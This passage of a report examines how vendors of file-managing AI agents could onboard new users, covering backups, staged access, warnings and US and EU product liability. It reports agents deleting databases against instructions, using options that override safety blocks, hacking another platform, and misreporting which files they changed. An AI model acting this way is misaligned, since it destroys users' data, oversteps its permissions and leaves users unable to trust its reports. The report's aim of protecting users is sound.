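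6. Report what changed. The software should make this list by comparing the folder before and after, not by asking the model. Mittal and colleagues also analysed posts on Reddit and found that 10.3 percent of the 6,623 failures described there involved agents misreporting their own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files as it had reported. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that users may regain control only after the consequential actions are over, so even an accurate list is no substitute for the copy.
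7. Widen access later, in stages.

Practice with failures has the strongest evidence, although that evidence comes from simulators. The backup and the copy need less evidence because they protect the files whether or not the user has learned anything.

### Widening access in stages

Staged access means that an agent starts with few abilities and gains others as the user becomes ready to oversee them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recommends its lowest level, at which the user stays in charge and the agent helps only on request, for work where mistakes would be serious. It also describes this level as particularly useful for people who are still developing a skill. Product Talk describes seven tiers of risk, from reading one folder to installing extensions. Even at the lowest tier, the contents of any file Claude reads go to Anthropic's servers, and users can't undo that.

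For an office worker, the stages might look like this:

| The agent may | Before this stage, the user has |
|---|---|
| Read one folder and answer questions | Removed private files from it |
| Change files in a folder of copies | Seen a planted error and how to find it |
| Change originals in chosen folders | Restored a file from a backup |
| Send messages or make purchases, with approval each time | Checked several drafts that the agent did not send |

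Counting successful tasks would be a poor way to decide when to widen access, because serious errors are so rare that people who never check anything would usually pass too. The order in which access widens should also depend on what users can undo, as well as how important a task seems. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* trusted the agent least with sending an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Checking the files for a graded assignment had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction, perhaps because they could verify the answer.

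Advice alone is an unreliable way to get new users to expand an agent's access gradually, because it can go out of date. Product Talk tells readers that Claude can only read files in the current folder unless they allow more, which is no longer true in auto mode. Dartmouth's August guide repeats Anthropic's promise that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, which Anthropic has since qualified. Limits built into the product would not become outdated in the same way.

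### A sample first-run notice

The following notice is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It would appear when a user first connects a folder:

> Warning: this agent can overwrite or delete your files, even if you only ask it to sort or rename them. Its report may sound fine when files are missing. Copy this folder now, and let the agent work only on the copy. When it finishes, open your most important files in the copy, and keep the original for at least a month.

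The first sentence states the hazard and corrects the natural assumption that files are at risk only when the user asks for a deletion. The second is there because users tend to judge the work by the closing report. The third gives one step that anyone can take, including people who couldn't recognise a wrong deletion. The last gives users a way to check the work and also allows for that check failing, since they will miss some errors and may need the original weeks later.

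The warning "AI can make mistakes" does none of this. A user can agree with it and still connect the only copy of the folder. *Assistant or Actor?* cites a study by Virk and Liu in which people who didn't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. The sample notice might not have helped them find the flaws either, but users can follow its most important instruction without finding any.

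The notice covers only files, so an agent with access to email would need a different one. It should disappear once the user has made the copy, because people would soon stop reading it if it stayed. If the software made the copy itself, the vendor could drop the third sentence, and the notice would matter much less.

### What design guidance asks for

Published guidance supports telling users about limits early. Google PAIR asks designers to be open about what a system can and can't do, especially when the stakes are high. Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction start with making clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. *Show capabilities and limitations*, a design pattern from Projects by IF's catalogue, recommends short statements before first use and reminders when a limit becomes relevant.

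This advice suits systems that make predictions or recommendations better than systems that act. People can ignore a film recommendation if they know it may be wrong. But before they connect a folder to an agent, they need to know what the agent can access and how to undo its changes, as well as how often it makes mistakes.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, make a similar criticism of the 2019 guidelines, which they say mainly suit limited tasks such as search. They derive 14 principles for agents from 106 papers. They ask designers to brief users before first use, and to provide a learning period and structured onboarding before the agent acts. They also ask designers to put more effort into preventing serious errors, such as wrong actions, than minor ones.

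These principles come much closer to what newcomers need, but the evidence behind them is indirect. The onboarding studies cited for them include work on a conversational agent for autistic teenagers and a mindfulness agent for people with dementia. None of the 14 principles mentions backups. The three on handling failures cover clearing up misunderstandings, treating errors according to their consequences, and repairing trust, but not recovering files.

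### Whether friction loses customers

A vendor may object that every extra step loses customers. A newcomer who wants to sort invoices may give up during a practice exercise with made-up ones. Some evidence supports this worry. For example, in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people were less willing to use a system that expressed doubt.

Planted errors could also put people off. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust fell sharply after an early failure and stayed below that of students who had not seen one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites research in which people judged a predictive model less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. A practice error that a careful person could have made may therefore harm the product's reputation less than an absurd one.

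Losing files surely drives customers away, but careful onboarding can drive away more customers than it saves. Suppose each newcomer gives the agent 20 tasks in the first month, and one task in 1,000 ends in a damaging error. About 2 percent of newcomers will suffer damage that month, and if half of them leave, the vendor loses 1 percent of its new customers. An exercise that prevented all of this damage but put off 2 percent of newcomers would still lose the vendor more customers that month than it saved.

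These numbers are invented, and they leave out later months, bad publicity and the value of the files to their owners. But they show why a vendor might skip an exercise that would be good for users. The objection is much weaker against automatic copies and recoverable deletion, which hardly interrupt anyone. How specific the lesson is also matters, since Ayre and colleagues lowered people's interest in risky questions without lowering their interest in the others.

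### How a vendor could test its onboarding

A vendor could settle much of this with an experiment. It would randomly assign newcomers to an ordinary tutorial, the same tutorial with a specific notice, or the tutorial with both a notice and a planted error that is explained afterwards. Everyone would then do two more practice jobs with invented files, one with a harmless planted error and one without. The agent's reports would sound equally confident for both jobs.

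The main measure would be how many people caught the error before accepting the work. The sound job checks for indiscriminate suspicion. If 60 percent report a problem in the faulty folder but 50 percent also report one in the sound folder, they have mostly learned to report problems whether or not any exist. The vendor should also record how many people copy their own folder before connecting it, how many abandon the session, and how many are still using the agent a month later.

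Several weeks later, the vendor would repeat the test with new files and a different kind of error. This would show whether users still applied the lesson after a run of successful tasks, and whether they could apply it beyond the original example. The vendor should tell users in advance that practice jobs may contain planted errors, and should never plant one in a user's own files. The warning will make users more alert than usual, so the results would be a best case.

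Catching planted errors is still only a proxy for losing fewer files. A vendor would need about 2,300 newcomers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent in the share who suffer damage in their first month. Most university researchers could not recruit that many, but a company with millions of users easily could.

Questionnaires would be a poor replacement. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise that raised people's scores on an AI literacy scale from 51.4 to 55.2 compared with a control group, but made no significant difference on the two items about persuasion by AI. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers about their own abilities and attitudes didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. What a questionnaire asks may matter, though. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, confidence was a poor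 guide, but people who caught a silent defect rated their own checking as more thorough than people who missed it (4.14 out of 5, against 3.49). A vendor that can only run a survey should ask people how thoroughly they checked rather than how confident they feel.

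## Who has a legal duty to warn

Vendors have largely decided for themselves what to tell new users. The law can make them pay for an inadequate warning, but it would do little for most people whose files agents have destroyed. US courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product or whether deleted files count as damaged property, and new EU rules cover deleted files only if the owner didn't use them for work.

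### Blaming the user, the model or the tool

After an accident, bystanders tend to blame the user. When PocketOS lost its database, Crane posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* under the name lifeof_jer. Someone on a FreeBSD forum responded by asking who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, sums up Reddit's view of the Windows junction case as "a classic case of FAFO", slang for bringing trouble on yourself. That view is harsh, because the developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone.

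These commenters have no obvious commercial interest. Alexey Grigorev blames himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent", and he also has nothing to gain from doing so. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), his new precautions are extra backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion, none of which changes the agent.

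Others say the model disobeyed. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database and generated a message admitting that it had violated explicit instructions. A Railway employee told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had deleted PocketOS's data. Railway hosted the data and offers its own agent, so it has a reason to describe the deletion that way.

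Crane mostly blames the tools. He criticises Railway for deleting the data without asking for confirmation and for giving its tokens "blanket permissions", and he accuses Cursor of making false claims about its safeguards. Crane had to answer to his own customers, so he has an interest in where the blame falls. But Railway concedes much of his case. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, that Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while deletions through the interface the agent used took effect immediately. Railway also didn't make it obvious how much access each kind of token gave.

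Madden (2026) calls such losses "tool failures" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software, and the post promotes a new version of that software as the solution. The argument is still somewhat persuasive, because when a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block. A person may read that as a warning, but an agent trying to finish its task may use the option.

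A stored token with too much access, the agent's guess and Railway's instant deletion all contributed to the loss at PocketOS. Several parties can be legally responsible for the same loss, and a user's own carelessness can reduce what the others owe.

### The US rule on inadequate warnings

State courts make most US product liability law. Many of them draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary that doesn't bind them. It distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate instructions or warnings. Under section 2(c), a product is defective for lack of a warning if:

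- it posed a foreseeable risk of harm;
- reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided that risk; and
- leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

The user must also show that the missing warning caused the harm.

Foreseeability would be easy to prove against the vendor of an agent that sorts files. Anthropic, for example, mentioned deleted files on the day it announced Cowork, so it could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the risk.

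Deciding what a reasonable warning would have been is harder. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that warnings cost so little that leaving one out can look negligent even if the warning would have prevented only a modest number of injuries. But if courts demanded a warning for every small risk, users would stop reading warnings. The legal scholars Henderson and Twerski want plaintiffs to propose a specific alternative warning, and a review in the online law journal Jotwell supports the idea. Someone who lost a folder of invoices could propose "Copy this folder before you connect it", and the court could ask whether that sentence would have helped.

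Causation depends on what the user would have done if given a better warning. In *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written when the Restatement was still a draft, Geistfeld objects to making plaintiffs prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Most courts at the time presumed that it would have, and Geistfeld argues that sellers have too little incentive to warn without this presumption.

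A vendor sued over a missing warning could cite the evidence that people ignore warnings to argue that the user would have clicked past any notice. A user suing over the product's design could cite the same evidence to show that a notice was no substitute for a bin from which deleted data could be recovered. Crane has an unusually good answer to the vendor's argument about causation, because he says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known that a token made for routine work on web domains could also delete live data.

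The Restatement doesn't require sellers to warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known, partly because such warnings can distract people from less obvious dangers. A vendor might argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. A user could reply that hardly anyone expects an agent to delete a syllabus while updating page numbers. The outcome would depend on how specifically the court defined the danger and who the product was for. A court might expect a programmer to know what a deletion command does, but not an office worker who uses Cowork.

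According to the Restatement, if a seller can reasonably design a risk out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place also generally doesn't excuse the poor design. Safety engineers have a similar rule, which treats warnings as a last resort.

The biggest obstacle to a duty to warn may be the kind of loss. According to a course outline from NYU Law, the Restatement's basic rule covers harm to persons or property. US courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, and it is uncertain whether they would treat a deleted file as damaged property or a financial loss.

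### Whether AI software is a product

Product liability law generally covers products, not services. The best-known AI case on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself, allegedly after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that a federal court in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss in May 2025. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) add that the court found the failure-to-warn claim sufficiently stated.

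Under the ruling, the app counts as a product only if the defect lies in its design, not in the ideas it expresses, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. But according to another Mondaq article, the court left the question open. The case settled before the court decided whether the claims were justified.

AI companies continue to dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings there, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Google argued in May that a chatbot's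 changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Product law might fit agents better than it fits chatbots. A command that deletes a folder doesn't express an idea, and leaving out an undo function is a specific design choice. The National Law Review notes that design claims against AI companies may be difficult because nobody programs a particular output. Someone whose files an agent deleted could avoid that difficulty by pointing to the ordinary software around the model, which could have moved files to a bin whenever the model issued a delete command. No court seems to have considered this argument yet.

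### Deceptive claims and hidden exceptions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices in the sale of products and services. Under its long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove actual harm, such as a lost file. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay of advertising an AI "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

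The FTC's guide to online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), tells businesses to put any necessary qualification close to the claim, where people will notice it, and not behind a vague link. Businesses can use a qualification to explain a claim, but not to correct a false one.

Anthropic's promise about deletion in Cowork shows how this could apply to agents. The promise was unqualified, and the exception for computer use appeared only on the safety page. The FTC could argue that a reasonable customer would rely on the promise and not make a backup. A general notice that Claude can make mistakes probably wouldn't help Anthropic much, because it doesn't correct the specific promise. Anthropic could reply that the promise is true for most uses and that it published the exception. There is no sign that the FTC has taken up the matter.

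Users can't sue under the federal ban, but many state consumer laws let them. State officials are already using such laws against AI companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general in one October week. Texas also sued that month, accusing OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The Texas complaint is about a chatbot's advice rather than an agent's actions.

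### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law is much clearer about software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

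According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to adopt national laws. Some countries will be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on December 4, while Germany published its law in October.

Existing agents, such as Cowork, which came out in January 2026, may stay under the old 1985 rules for some time. The directive treats a product as new if an update modifies it substantially, for example by increasing its risk and changing its purpose in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. Courts will have to decide which updates to an agent count as substantial.

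Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's instructions and presentation, the needs of its intended users and how people can be expected to use it. But according to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

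Two other passages bear on the dispute over blame. Under the first, a product's expected use includes foreseeable lapses, such as a machine operator losing concentration. By analogy, a court might expect a vendor to plan for users who see so many approval prompts that they click "Allow" without reading them. Under the second, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm it causes. A vendor would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that its own model disobeyed. It could do better by blaming the user, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault.

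The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A user who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose evidence. Without that evidence, the user may have little except the agent's own account of what went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even with disclosure, the user only has to show that a defect is likely.

### Family photographs and lecture notes

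The directive covers the destruction of data and gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example. It excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately.

| | Family photographs | A professor's lecture notes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive cover them? | Yes, if the family doesn't use them for work | No |
| If a free backup exists | Probably nothing to compensate | Nothing under the directive |
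| If no backup exists | The cost of recovery, and perhaps payment for emotional loss | Nothing under the directive |

Suppose an agent deletes a family's only holiday photographs while removing duplicates. If the agent is defective, the family could claim the price of a data recovery service. If recovery fails, the claim may be worth little, because such photographs have almost no market value and compensation for emotional loss depends on national law. The vendor could also argue that the family was at fault for having no backup. That argument would be stronger if the product had displayed a clear instruction to back up the folder before connecting it. A good warning could therefore reduce what the vendor owes, even though it can't make a defective product safe.

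William Baude would have no claim under these rules even if he worked in Europe, because he used the notes for his job and got them back from Dropbox. A student's notes from the same lectures would more likely qualify, since studying isn't usually a profession, but no court has yet had to decide this.

The final directive excludes data files used for both work and private life, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The European Commission's original proposal excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. Under that version, a professor who also used old work notes for a private reading group might have had a claim. The final directive does cover physical property used for both purposes, so a damaged laptop could qualify even when the files on it do not.

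Most of the known accidents would also fall outside the directive. Only people can claim, not companies such as PocketOS, and most of the individual developers lost work files, which it doesn't cover. Money that an agent wastes or sends to the wrong person isn't covered on its own either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

People who lose work data must rely on national contract and negligence law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

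### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates what companies must do before anything goes wrong. It contains three duties that sound as if they would help new users of agents:

| Duty | What it requires | Does it help someone using an office agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 50) | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | It applies, but adds little |
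| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Explain a high-risk system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight | Usually doesn't apply |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Concerns training for staff and others who operate AI for an organisation | Possibly at work, not at home |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the act's transparency duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and that the July amendment didn't postpone it. People who open Claude or ChatGPT already know they are using AI, but the duty doesn't require a vendor to tell them that the agent may delete files or that its report may be wrong.

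The duty to provide instructions comes much closer to what newcomers need. The Act also requires vendors to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much, but both duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. An agent that sorts invoices isn't high-risk, although a company that adapts it to rank applicants may take on the vendor's duties. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses like this to December 2, 2027.

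The literacy duty originally required companies that provide or use AI to take measures to train their staff. In 2025, the Commission proposed that governments should only encourage such training. The difference matters to an accountant whose employer introduces an agent, but neither version would require vendors to train their customers, so someone who tries Cowork at home would get no training under either.

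### What terms of service can exclude

Companies often make customers bear the losses an agent causes. JPMorgan does so, according to ActuIA. OpenAI's US consumer terms in 2025 supplied its services "as is" and limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. For someone who had paid $20 a month for all 12 months, the limit would be $240, which may not cover a data recovery service.

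US courts often enforce such limits when the loss is financial. Under the Restatement, they don't apply to product liability claims for injuries to people, but claims for damaged property don't get the same protection. A court that treated deleted files as property might therefore apply the $240 limit.

European consumers have stronger protection. The new directive doesn't let a manufacturer limit or exclude its liability by contract, so a clause like OpenAI's couldn't block the family's claim for its photographs. Under older EU rules, an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. A digital service must also match its description. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand a correction and, in some cases, get a price reduction or end the contract. These rights may get a subscriber some money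 back, but compensation for lost files would depend on national law.

### Lawsuits so far

No user seems to have been reported as suing over the destruction of their own data by an agent. The agent cases that have reached court concern harm to outsiders. In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI because its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over similar break-ins. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not compensation for lost files.

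If a court held a vendor responsible for its agents' conduct, users could cite the ruling. But they would have a weaker case than outsiders, because they chose to use the agent, accepted the vendor's terms and gave the agent access to their files.

The lack of lawsuits by users doesn't show that their losses are rare. Baude, Grigorev and PocketOS got their data back, which left them with less to claim. Others may have lost files worth less than a lawyer's fee. Some vendors' terms also require private arbitration, which may leave no public record of a claim.
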